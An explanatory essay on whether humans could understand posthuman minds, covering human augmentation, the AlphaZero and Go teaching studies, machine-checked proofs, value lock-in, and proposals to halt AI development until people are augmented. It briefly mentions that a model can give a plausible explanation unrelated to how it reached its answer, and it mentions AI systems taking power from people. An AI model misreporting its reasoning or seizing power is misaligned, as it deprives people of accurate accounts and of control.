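Hanson rejected the idea that a mind can understand only minds less advanced than itself. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. People can use language and logic to describe minds quite unlike their own, and they have built sciences of mind such as neuroscience and computer science. If understanding posthuman minds required new concepts, he saw little reason to think people couldn't learn them. He added that groups already understand things that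 no single member does.

This is a good argument that Tom could explain, in general terms, how a posthuman mind works, but a weaker one that he could follow its thoughts. He can learn that a chess program searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and still not see why it gave up a rook.

Damien Sullivan made the stronger claim that people could follow the thoughts too. He relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that one simple machine can carry out any procedure that any other such machine can, if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever Turing's machine does. Sullivan concluded that a superintelligence would differ from us in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. He thought a difference in kind would be more like the one between any computer and a wristwatch. If he is right, Vinge was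 wrong to compare us to a dog that gains no insight from thinking fast for a thousand years, because people, unlike dogs, can carry out any procedure a computer can.

But a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this objection in 1980, with the example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Tom could likewise work through a posthuman's thought operation by operation and still not understand it.

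Tom wouldn't live long enough to finish anyway. If one second of posthuman thought takes 10¹⁵ basic operations, and he does one every second without sleeping, he needs about 32 million years. DragonGod's *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid* is a forum debate about whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. It soon turned to whether the answer matters, perhaps because of this practical limit. One participant didn't know the answer and couldn't think of a practical purpose for which anyone needed it. Another gave the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could have learned the recipe in a day, but that doesn't help him if the other man already has a cannon.

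People usually follow reasoning without repeating every operation behind it. It may take someone years to find a proof that a teacher can explain in ten minutes. Tom's chances therefore depend less on Turing's result than on how often posthuman reasoning has a short version, which nobody knows. A few principles might explain a bridge design, while a forecast of next year's elections might depend on a million small facts about voters that can't be summarized without losing what made the forecast accurate.

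Even with short versions, Tom might fall behind. In July 1998, a contributor to the *Re: The Singularity* discussion expected a superintelligence to be understandable in principle and eventually in detail, but warned that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. Suppose posthumans have one important new idea a day and Tom needs a week to learn each one. After a year he has learned 52 of them, and the next on his list is about ten months old. After ten years he is more than eight and a half years behind. He can skip the less important ideas, but he has to trust somebody to tell him which ones to skip.

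### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, though he noted that several of his reasons assumed superhumans would be like large distributed computer systems, which split up and recombine. He was prepared to defend his milder claim that progress would become less understandable, which few of his critics needed to reject.

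He had also come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human mind. Most of our own thinking is unconscious, and a superhuman might just have far more unconscious thought. Talking to one would be like talking to a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Tom would understand it about as well as it understood itself. He could follow everything it consciously thought, but if he asked why it had chosen one plan over another, it might have to say that the plan had felt right.

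Vinge could also imagine the opposite, that people might not recognise a superhuman as an intelligence at all and take it for another force of nature. They might then learn to predict it as they predict the weather, without asking what it wanted.

### Universality and closure

The physicist David Deutsch defends a view close to Sullivan's in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any being could. Other minds may be faster or have more memory, but in his view people can use computers to add both. Deutsch argues that if part of the world lay beyond human explanation, we might as well believe that magic ruled it. Since the part we understand depends on the rest, we would then have no good reason to trust any of our explanations.

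The philosopher Colin McGinn argued the opposite in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that humans can grasp, though none of these things is magical. McGinn thought that the property of the brain that explains consciousness is closed to us. He argued that introspection shows us consciousness but not how it depends on the brain, and that studying the brain never shows us consciousness.

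Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether a universal machine must be able to form new concepts. Turing's result guarantees that a person can run any program they are given, but not that they will ever think of the idea behind it or grasp it when told. So Deutsch needs more than Turing's result, and his argument about magic mostly shows how unwelcome cognitive closure would be. Rats have explained part of their world well enough to find food, and their explanations still work even though they can't explain quantum mechanics. McGinn's evidence isn't strong either, since people failed for thousands of years to explain how children inherit their parents' features and then worked out most of it within about a century.

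A posthuman teacher could provide better evidence than either of them has. If she had a successful theory of consciousness, and the most capable human students still couldn't understand it after fifty years of lessons, McGinn would look right, unless she had taught it badly.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden doubts that we can settle such questions beforehand. He uses "posthuman" for a descendant of our technology that has become independent of human society, so a very clever being that stayed within it wouldn't count. Many philosophers have thought that any mind must resemble ours in certain ways, such as having beliefs it can give reasons for or a language we could in principle translate. Roden argues that nobody has established such limits. We can't even describe all of our own experience, since we can tell apart many more shades of red than we can name or remember.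 Without known limits on what a mind can be, we can't work out what posthumans will be like by reasoning alone, and could find out only by making or meeting them.

Roden's argument is about what we can know before posthumans exist, so it is compatible with Tom getting on well with them once they do. It most seriously weakens Bostrom's appeal to economic rationality, which assumes that posthumans will be agents of a familiar kind. It barely affects Nielsen's argument, because the speed of light limits anything that sends a signal, whatever its mind is like. It also creates a problem for anyone deciding whether to create posthumans, because they would have to create some to find out whether doing so was a good idea.

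### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

There are no posthumans to study, but people have spent years studying programs that are much better than they are at one thing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach top chess players ideas they had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

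When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns it into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took the line of play the program had chosen and a worse line that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and looked for it as a list of weights, *v*, that gives the chosen line a score at least as high at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected).

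Many lists satisfy this, so they picked the simplest, meaning the one whose weights had the smallest sum of absolute values, excluding the list of all zeros. For concepts that make the program avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the lists were useless, either because people already knew the concept or because it applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play the right moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. Fifty rounds of this training brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Next they kept only the concepts they could build more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of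 those left. About 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would survive both filters.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would attack on the king's side by taking a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues think the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human rules, and that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions.

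This is encouraging for Tom in one respect. The grandmasters could have followed the reasoning all along but lacked a teacher. The training of the student network also suggests that some hard-won knowledge can be condensed. But four people are a very small sample, and they were chosen because they were exceptionally good at chess. The filters also selected concepts for being teachable, so we can't use the experiment to estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. We can't treat the 97.6 per cent as beyond human understanding either, because much of it was probably familiar or useless.

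The evidence that AlphaZero knows things people don't is also less direct than it sounds. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from its own games, then counted the independent directions in which the resulting lists of numbers varied. In one late layer there were 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5 per cent more. Both counts describe how AlphaZero represents games, so they don't compare its mind with a grandmaster's.

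### What Go players learned

The evidence from Go covers many more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals played significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, which may partly explain the improvement. Shin and colleagues suggest that people picked up ideas from the programs and then developed new ones of their own.

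An earlier analysis of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that seeing only a program's moves may not have helped players much. They seem to have improved when they could also see its reasoning, meaning the continuations it had searched and how it rated them. Likewise, Tom might understand no more than before if a posthuman gave him only correct answers.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), learning from machines has since become easier because models can now explain their reasoning in English. Accurate explanations would help Tom a good deal. But a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a beginner may not be able to tell.

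Board games are probably an easy case. Davidmanheim points out in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that superhuman chess is still chess. The pieces move the same way and the aim is still checkmate however strong the player is, so people can mostly see what is going on. He thinks this depends on the domain. A posthuman running a city could invent new tools, such as a new kind of contract, and Tom might not even know that the posthuman was pursuing a goal with them.

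### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, people can now sometimes be sure that a machine is right before they understand why. Suppose an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is almost certainly true, even if no mathematician has read it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A machine-written proof that no program has checked could contain errors.

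There is a precedent from 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone would want to check by hand. Some mathematicians complained that they had learned the theorem was true but not why. Being sure of a result in this way isn't any of the four kinds of understanding, but it is just as good for some purposes, such as when an engineer needs to use the theorem.

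An AI system might also write more proofs than people could read. Suppose it produced 700, and a specialist needed two weeks to understand each one. A single reader would take nearly 27 years, but a hundred could finish in 14 weeks. Sharing the work would therefore help a great deal, in line with Hanson's point that groups understand more than individuals. But if the system wrote another 700 every month, the hundred readers would never catch up, and mathematicians would have to decide which theorems were worth understanding and take the rest on trust.

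Formal checking also works only for claims someone can state precisely in Lean. A posthuman who advised Tom's government to sign a treaty could give reasons, but no program could check them line by line. Even in mathematics, the theorems so far have mostly answered questions that people posed in terms they had defined. A posthuman might prove something about objects she had invented herself. Lean could confirm the proof, but perhaps no human reader would see why anyone had wanted to prove it.

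### What the machines can't tell us

Chess, Go and mathematics support Sullivan on one point, since limited time and memory do seem to have been much of what held people back. Given good examples or visible reasoning, players learned from machines they could not have matched, and mathematicians settled the four-colour problem with a computer that could check more cases than they could. But these cases don't show whether Deutsch or McGinn is right, because they include only the machine ideas that people came to understand. If AlphaZero also has ideas that human minds cannot grasp, we could not tell them from ideas that nobody has yet explained well, since both would look to us like good moves with no particular reason behind them.

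The cases also don't show whether people could understand what a posthuman experiences. Most people doubt that AlphaZero experiences anything, and the grandmasters didn't need to settle that question to learn from it. In an interview that More reprints in part, Vinge told Natasha Vita-More that he had tried in his stories to imagine emotions that superhumans have and humans don't. A reader can learn what causes such an emotion and what someone who feels it does next, but can't feel it by reading about it. Tom can't feel what shared composition is like for Ruth either. He can hear the music and read an accurate account of how the implant works, and she can tell him that the experience is a little like singing in a choir.

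## How strange would the new world look to people augmented along the way?

Much of the posthuman world would look ordinary to Ruth, who augmented herself by steps, because she met it one piece at a time. It is less certain that she would understand it. Most people are used to the electricity grid but couldn't explain how its operators keep it running. Ruth could follow events only if her abilities had grown about as fast as the world's complexity.

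### A horizon for each observer

People reach what Chislenko called the "concept horizon" at different times, and the horizon moves as they change. In 1998, he thought that most people had already reached theirs, and that from then on the mix of ever smarter people and machines would look about equally confusing to them, however fast that mix changed.

Damien Sullivan also thought the singularity might be largely a matter of perspective. Progress looks bewildering if you imagine yourself standing still, like a chimpanzee being driven extinct by early humans. But some people keep learning and adapting, and Sullivan saw no reason why those at the front should lose track of changes they were causing. He thought everyone else could keep up too, though perhaps only after much better schooling. However, his evidence came from people keeping up with other people. A keen reader can follow a field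 whose researchers work at human speed, but might be lost if those researchers thought a thousand times faster.

Kurzweil imagines researchers like that in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), a chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expects technical growth to stay finite but become so fast that it seems to "rupture the fabric of human history", at least to unenhanced people. Enhanced people would see no rupture, because their ability to understand would have grown too. In his exchange with More, Kurzweil claimed more cautiously that someone could understand the changes at any given time, though perhaps only a superintelligence. That could be true even if Ruth, with all her implants, understood none of them.

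In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person is there throughout. He compared the change to an embryo of four cells becoming a child. We could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description is not very informative.

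*The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, compares Kurzweil's singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the surface beyond which no signal can escape. To an observer at a fixed point outside, this surface looks like a singularity, while to someone falling in it always seems to be further down. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because the falling person does eventually cross the surface and then can't send word to anyone outside.

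Michael Lorrey, who also took part in the list debate, thought that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people's ability to see ahead would grow with their intelligence. But people can still catch up with their horizon, the furthest date they can usefully foresee, if it moves too slowly. It could move to a later date while getting closer in years, as More noted. Suppose that in 2030 Ruth can foresee twenty years ahead, and that she loses half a year of foresight every year. In 2040 she can see fifteen years ahead, so her horizon has moved from 2050 to 2055. At that rate, she reaches it in 2070.

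### How far people would fall behind

A simple model with invented numbers can show how fast augmentation would have to be. Suppose the complexity of the world doubles every year, and a person's grasp, meaning how much complexity they can follow, doubles every *d* years. If the two start out equal, then after *t* years the world exceeds the person's grasp by a factor of

2^(*t*(1 − 1/*d*)).

Suppose the world's complexity doubles every year, so that in ten years the world becomes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times more complex. Suppose also that people can get by until the world is 32 times more complex than they can follow, which is their horizon.

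| Time for grasp to double | How far behind after ten years | When they meet their horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,024-fold | 5 years |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 10 years |
| 15 months | 4-fold | 25 years |
| 1 year | Not behind | Never |

Someone whose grasp doubles every fifteen months is doing well after ten years but still meets a horizon fifteen years later, so augmentation that is nearly fast enough only postpones the horizon. How often people upgrade also matters. If Ruth gets an implant every five years, and each one lets her catch up with the world, she is 32-fold behind just before each operation. With a software update every six months, she would never be more than about 1.4-fold behind.

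No particular year stands out in this model, because the world becomes 2^*s* times more complex over any period of *s* years. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues on his blog, The Technium, that an exponential curve always seems to shoot up towards infinity at about the time someone draws it. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", but someone who drew the same kind of curve in 1980 could have put the knee in 1980.

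### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people keep everything they have learned. In *Peri-Singular* (2026), the virtual-reality expert Mark Pesce quotes Kim Chae-young, a leading Go player, as saying that she needed time to abandon everything she had learned before AI changed the game. If a fifth of what Ruth understands becomes useless each year, she has to replace that as well as learn more. To double her understanding within the year, she must learn 1.2 times as much as she knew at the start, rather than an equal amount.

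Specialisation improves the outlook. Sullivan remarked that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet airlines fly them safely. If a thousand people each understood a different thousandth of the world, the group might lose no understanding, though each person would have to know whom to ask and trust. An individual can therefore fall far behind while the institutions she relies on keep up.

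Some people will understand the world only through their tools. If Ruth's implant gives her finished conclusions, she may feel she is keeping up even though her own understanding hasn't changed. She could pass her horizon without noticing, because the implant would keep giving her answers.

The most serious omission is that the world's complexity depends partly on people. As Hanson reminded Finney, there have long been more new ideas than people could put to use, and unused ideas rarely complicate anyone's life. Progress might therefore slow down until enough people had caught up. But that slowdown would end if augmented people or machines could put new ideas to use among themselves without waiting for Tom.

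### Future shock levels

In 1999, Yudkowsky proposed five "future shock levels", an early attempt to grade how strange a future seems. Roughly, people at level 0 are comfortable with everyday technology, and people at level 1 with frontier technology, which then included virtual reality. Level 2 adds medical immortality and travel between planets, level 3 adds uploading and human-level AI, and level 4 adds minds far beyond human ones. According to Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, you have probably found your own level if the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky.

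People soon began to use the levels to describe the ideas that fascinated them. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, a mailing-list message from October 2000, Yudkowsky said he had meant the levels to measure what people could take in stride, not what they knew about. He joked that New Agers belonged at about level −3 because pyramids could still impress them.

A blog post called *shock levels are point estimates* treats the levels as beliefs about the future and argues that they exist only because people picture one future instead of a range. In its example, an ignorant forecaster gives each of four technologies a 20 per cent chance of arriving within a century. A better-informed one gives 70 per cent to molecular manufacturing, 8 per cent to faster-than-light travel, and 1 per cent each to psychic powers and perpetual motion. Both expect the same number of new technologies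 on average, since

4 × 0.2 = 0.7 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.8.

But if each forecaster pictures only the most likely future, the ignorant one pictures none of the four and the better-informed one pictures molecular manufacturing. The better-informed forecaster then appears to have a higher shock level.

Commenters replied that the levels describe comfort, and that someone can be comfortable discussing an idea without believing it. One said that standing at the edge of a cliff every day for a month would probably make a person less afraid of heights. This reading seems closer to what Yudkowsky meant, but it also makes shock levels a poor guide to understanding. Ruth's level would rise over thirty years because she lived among new things, whether or not she could explain any of them.

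### Three people in 2056

Suppose Ruth and Tom's friend Clara fell into a coma in 2026 and has just woken up, thirty years later, with her mind intact. Ruth and Tom have had those years to get used to the new world, but only Ruth is augmented. Clara, like Tom, is unaugmented, and she can compare the new world only with the one she knew in 2026.

Clara will be the most shocked. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky thinks that even a very good future would shock us if we arrived "without slow adaptation". Clara might be horrified to learn that Ruth lets colleagues into her thoughts, and explaining the benefits would not calm her right away.

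Tom finds it no more remarkable than a telephone call, because he has known about it for years. His advantage over Clara comes from exposure, and since they have the same kind of brain, she could eventually learn anything he has. Ruth's augmentation lets her follow a joint discussion that somebody would have to summarise for Tom.

Ruth may be the worst judge of how much has changed, because each year differed only slightly from the last. Clara can see the whole difference, and so can a historian with one recording from 2026 and another from 2056. Pesce, whom Vinge once called a "gradualist," compares this to reading the geological record, where a mass extinction can look almost instantaneous even if it took many thousands of years. He argues that a singularity might also look sudden only to people who sample history at long intervals.

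A slow change can still be hard to live through. Pesce describes the present as somewhere between barely affected and "utterly overwhelmed", and says he moves closer to being overwhelmed every day. He writes about programmers who feel grief and worthlessness as machines overtake them at work they were proud of. Ruth might go through several periods like that between implants and forget how bad they were, because each new implant made her competent again.

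Getting used to a strange world may not take thirty years. Yudkowsky once tried to invent a better society that would offend him as much as possible, including a ban on discussing science in public. He soon began to find it attractive and wondered whether getting rid of textbooks might be good. This is one writer's experience with a world he designed himself, but it suggests Clara's horror could fade well before she understood much.

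### When some people don't take part

Clara may in time feel at home, but Tom will keep falling further behind his sister. In 1998 Sandberg asked whether technology spreads fast enough to keep such gaps, which Finney called "social shear", from opening across a whole society. People who get a useful technology early gain an advantage that helps them get the next one early too. Scientists in poor countries, for example, couldn't afford important journals, which made it harder for them to do work that those journals would publish.

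Trade, open publication and cheaper products work in the other direction. Swedes used to call the mobile phone *yuppienalle*, "yuppie's teddy bear", because hardly anyone but the rich had one in the 1980s. By 1998 so many people owned one that it no longer showed status. Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because it would lack the specialists it needed. He thought intelligence amplification would speed up progress but might also help technology spread, so he couldn't say whether it would increase the differences between people.

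The phone is a reassuring precedent only if augmentation improves slowly enough. Suppose that the best augmentations double people's grasp every *D* years, and that late adopters get each version *L* years after early ones. The early adopters are then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

If the lag *L* and the doubling time *D* are both fifteen years, the factor is 2. If the doubling time falls to one year and the lag stays the same, the factor is 32,768. Kurzweil told More that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and a lag of one year would bring the factor back to 2. More was less sure, because habits and organisations change slowly. For a given doubling time, late adopters with a constant lag remain the same factor behind, but Tom never adopts, so he falls behind without limit.

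Genetic augmentation would divide people by age as well as by wealth. Sandberg thought a genetic upper class was very unlikely, because one would form only if the technology took longer than a human generation to spread. But even if every parent could use it immediately, the technology might improve every few years, and people would keep the version they were born with. A girl could be smarter than her sister ten years older, who could catch up only with an implant or some other method that works on adults.

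Benford expected most people not to take part at all. He argued that any singularity becomes non-singular once you add a "resistive term", since nothing works perfectly. In the growth model with φ = 2, for example, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, but if we add friction so that

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*² − *rX*³,

where *r* is a positive constant, growth stops at *X* = *g*/*r*. The level could still be very high. Benford also thought that a small group that went "beyond view" would need the rest of humanity for power and other necessities, and would have to protect itself from people's envy and outrage.

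He added that most people would barely be aware of such a group, which is hard to reconcile with their being outraged by it. Both could happen if people ignored the group at first and became outraged when it bought their water supply. The dependence he describes would also weaken if the group had machines that could run its power stations. Michael Nielsen was more hopeful about those left out. He suggested that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche where they didn't compete with people, so that parts of human life would go on much as before. In that case, Tom could understand his own town, but he would still depend on what the machines decided to do outside it.

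### When the break would disappear

The break in understanding would disappear only if nearly everyone took part and their understanding grew about as fast as the world's complexity. The lag between early and late adopters would also have to be short compared with the time augmentation took to double. People could then experience the posthuman world much as Ruth does, with some bad years between upgrades.

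Even if people were augmented at different speeds, there might be no sharp break between those at neighbouring levels. Where dialects change gradually from village to village, people can talk easily with those in the next village but not with those several hundred miles away. Similarly, Ruth's daughter could explain an idea to Ruth, who could explain part of it to Tom. Each explanation would lose something, and if each person passed on 80 per cent of what mattered, only about a third would be left after five explanations. The chain would also fail if everyone in the middle upgraded and nobody remained who could talk to both ends.

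If many people refused augmentation or couldn't afford it, a transhuman phase would only move the break. The break lies between machines and everyone else if machines come first, but if augmentation comes first, it could separate Ruth and Tom in their own home, years before any superintelligence existed.

A hard takeoff could bring back the first kind of break even after a successful transhuman phase. Kurzweil calculated that if scientists became a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. If Ruth could think ten times as fast as Tom, she would have the equivalent of ten hours to follow that progress. She would be almost as lost as her brother, and less used to living among minds she couldn't keep up with, because he would have done so for thirty years.

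## Should augmentation be put before superintelligence on purpose?

Some people want governments to halt AI development so that human augmentation can come first. They think unaugmented people may never learn to build a superintelligence safely. The proposal makes sense if they are right and a halt could last for decades, but it fails without a long halt because augmentation is too slow. Even with a long halt, augmented people might speed up dangerous research or come to want things that people today would reject.

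### The track hypothesis

The order could matter for a very long time if the first superintelligence settles what happens afterwards. Bostrom argued in the 1998 exchange that it might, because he expected a superintelligence to share its creators' values and to have the technology to make the world fit them. On this view, we could try to predict the far future by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is built, and working out which arrangement of matter would maximize each one. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because each set of values would put events on a track that they would then follow to its end.

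If he was right, a transhuman phase could change the whole future by changing the people who build superintelligence. People who had lived for thirty years with implants that linked their minds might build one that cared a great deal about shared minds and very little about privacy.

The hypothesis assumes that the founders have values definite enough to pass on, that they get so far ahead that no rival can stop them or force a compromise, and that the superintelligence keeps the values it starts with. Above all, it assumes that the founders succeed in giving it those values. Many researchers now think failure is the likely result, whereas Bostrom treated it as an accident. Getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it for superintelligence.

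Let *a* be the probability that the founders succeed, and let *V* be how good the resulting future is by today's values. If failure counts as zero, the expected value is *aV*. Suppose unaugmented founders have *a* = 0.1 and *V* = 0.9, which gives 0.09. Augmented founders might have *a* = 0.5 but *V* = 0.6, because their values have changed, which gives 0.30. Augmentation would then be well worth some value drift. But if unaugmented founders had *a* = 0.8, their expected value would be 0.72, and the augmented founders couldn't match it even if they were certain to succeed. People who think alignment is nearly impossible should therefore tolerate much more drift than people who think it is fairly easy.

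### Lock-in without a superintelligence

Events before the first superintelligence could also lock in parts of the future. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post by the founder of a research group on lock-in, uses the term for any feature of the world, including values, that becomes stable for centuries or longer. Typically this is a bad feature of human culture. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to study path-dependence, in which an early event makes a lasting difference without determining everything that follows. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century.

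Let *F* be the value of the future and *C* everything that happens by 2100. The total variance splits into two parts:

Var(*F*) = E[Var(*F* | *C*)] + Var(E[*F* | *C*]).

MacAskill estimates that this century's events will settle a third of the uncertainty and that the rest will remain in 2100. He expects most of that third to come from events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. He isn't confident that the events he has in mind will happen, and the figure is a personal judgement.

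Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, lists six ways it could happen:

- institutions that general AI systems enforce;
- a global concentration of power;
- widespread settlement of space;
- the first immortal beings;
- widespread design of new beings;
- the ability to modify oneself in significant and lasting ways.

The first shows why AI makes lock-in easier. Constitutions usually change because judges reinterpret them and their original supporters die. AI systems could keep an exact record of what the founders wanted and check their own copies against it for thousands of years.

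The last three could all come from augmentation. Drugs might keep a dictator alive for 500 years, parents might engineer their children to be obedient, and a believer might alter her brain so she could never doubt again. Putting augmentation first could therefore cause the kind of lock-in its supporters hope to avoid, and sooner. The danger would be much smaller if governments allowed better memory and reasoning but banned engineering for obedience.

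Locking in values that seem good isn't safe, since a European government that had permanently fixed its values in 1700 would probably have kept slavery. The summary of a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, warns of making errors permanent before we can recognize them.

### Halt, then augment

In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach superintelligence quickly and saw augmented people as a fallback, but he now wants AI development to stop while people augment themselves. He and Nate Soares make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from something that merely feels like one, though they don't think the problem is unsolvable. They compare these researchers to alchemists who were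 sure they were about to make gold. Scientists can usually recover from such mistakes because an experiment eventually exposes them, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone.

They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. Einstein is their example of someone who found the right theory from very little evidence. But he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Genius evidently doesn't guarantee the judgement they want, though greater genius might bring more of it.

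Yudkowsky and Soares think the halt has to come first because a large number of augmented researchers might need years or decades. They don't want augmented people to race the AI companies. They call augmentation the most promising of several options, but say it may not work out and invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose survey of strong amplification methods favours germline engineering, defends the plan at more length in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, here the risk that AI kills everyone. He argues mainly that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, someone who just wants to build a powerful AI can use trial and error, but someone who wants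 a safe one may get only one attempt and has to work out most of the answer beforehand. Greater intelligence should therefore help the second person more.

He also argues that abundance would weaken the motive to build risky AI. People want AI partly for cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of human geniuses were already supplying these, building risky AI would be less tempting and harder to justify in public. That seems right for patients and voters, but less so for companies and armies. A company that employed a thousand expensive geniuses would have a strong reason to replace them with software, and a government that feared its rival would want the better weapon even if its citizens were rich.

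Benson-Tilsen also expects social pressure to help. An AI researcher today can dismiss warnings by telling himself that he is smart and that his critics don't understand the technology. This would be harder if many people were clearly smarter and better informed than he was, and nearly all of them said he should stop.

Little money goes into human augmentation. The charitable Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to work on human self-enhancement and empowerment. One participant in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's sequel guesses that strong genetic methods might need $200 million to $1 billion and five to ten years of work, after which the children would still have to grow up.

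### Would augmented people speed up the wrong research?

In that sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why amplification might do harm. He doesn't believe all of them and says some are more persuasive than others.

He divides research towards general AI into two kinds. "Red" research runs ideas that already work on huge amounts of computing power. "Blue" research looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Blue research is limited mainly by how difficult the ideas are, so cleverer people would speed it up more than they would speed up most other work. During a halt, inspectors would also find it harder to detect than Red research, because they can look for large data centres and Blue research may not need one.

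Augmentation might help safety research less than AI development. Much safety research can't proceed by experiment, because the most important problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to build. It is also harder to divide among many people, because researchers have to understand many known obstacles before they can contribute. Many fairly clever people could therefore help AI development a good deal, while safety research might need a few extraordinary ones. Regulation could benefit least, because it depends on explaining, negotiating and changing people's minds, and most of the people involved would be unaugmented adults.

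To illustrate how much these differences matter with invented figures, suppose that at today's pace a safe design is 60 years away and a dangerous superintelligence is 20 years away.

| Situation | Safe design | Dangerous superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, no augmentation | 60 years | 20 years |
| No halt, augmentation doubles both speeds | 30 years | 10 years |
| Halt cuts dangerous research to a fifth | 60 years | 100 years |
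| Same halt, augmentation doubles both speeds | 30 years | 50 years |
| Same halt, augmentation doubles safety research and quadruples dangerous research | 30 years | 25 years |

In this model, the halt changes which kind of research finishes first. Augmentation that helps both kinds equally only makes the first one finish sooner. If augmentation helps dangerous research twice as much as the other kind, it cancels the benefit of the halt. On these figures, someone who had secured a good halt would do better not to augment people.

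Yudkowsky would reject the figure of 60 years. If unaugmented people would never find a safe design, a halt would only postpone disaster, and ending the danger would require augmentation. So the case for augmenting people on purpose depends more on whether unaugmented people can solve the safety problem than on how long they would take. Current failures can't settle this, because twenty years of failure is roughly what we would see whether the problem was impossible for them or just very slow to solve.

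Augmented people might also choose badly what to work on. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that almost none of the millions of people who already have an IQ above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concludes that strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Many of those people have presumably heard the warnings and disagree with them, or have families to support, so the evidence is weaker than it first looks. But it still counts against expecting cleverer people to take up safety work without being asked.

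Augmented people's values could drift too. Benson-Tilsen warns that the first people to accept augmentation may be unusually reckless or contemptuous of rules, and that persecution might make them more so. Parents and teachers might find it hard to pass on their ethics to children who think very differently from them. He compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. He also grants that better values may spread slowly no matter how clever people are, because people need time to face conflicts in what they care about and decide what to do.

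His usual reply to such objections is that wisdom and good institutions are also hard problems that need more brainpower. This works only if the extra brainpower arrives before the harm. It fails if the first augmented generation builds a dangerous AI at 25, before gaining the wisdom it might have had at 50.

### Is a larger human mind any safer?

Critics call the case for putting augmentation first inconsistent. Its supporters distrust a machine far cleverer than we are because we don't understand how its mind works and can't be sure its values will stay the same as it grows. The critics reply that we don't understand the human brain either, so anyone who fears a superintelligent machine should also fear a person with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status.

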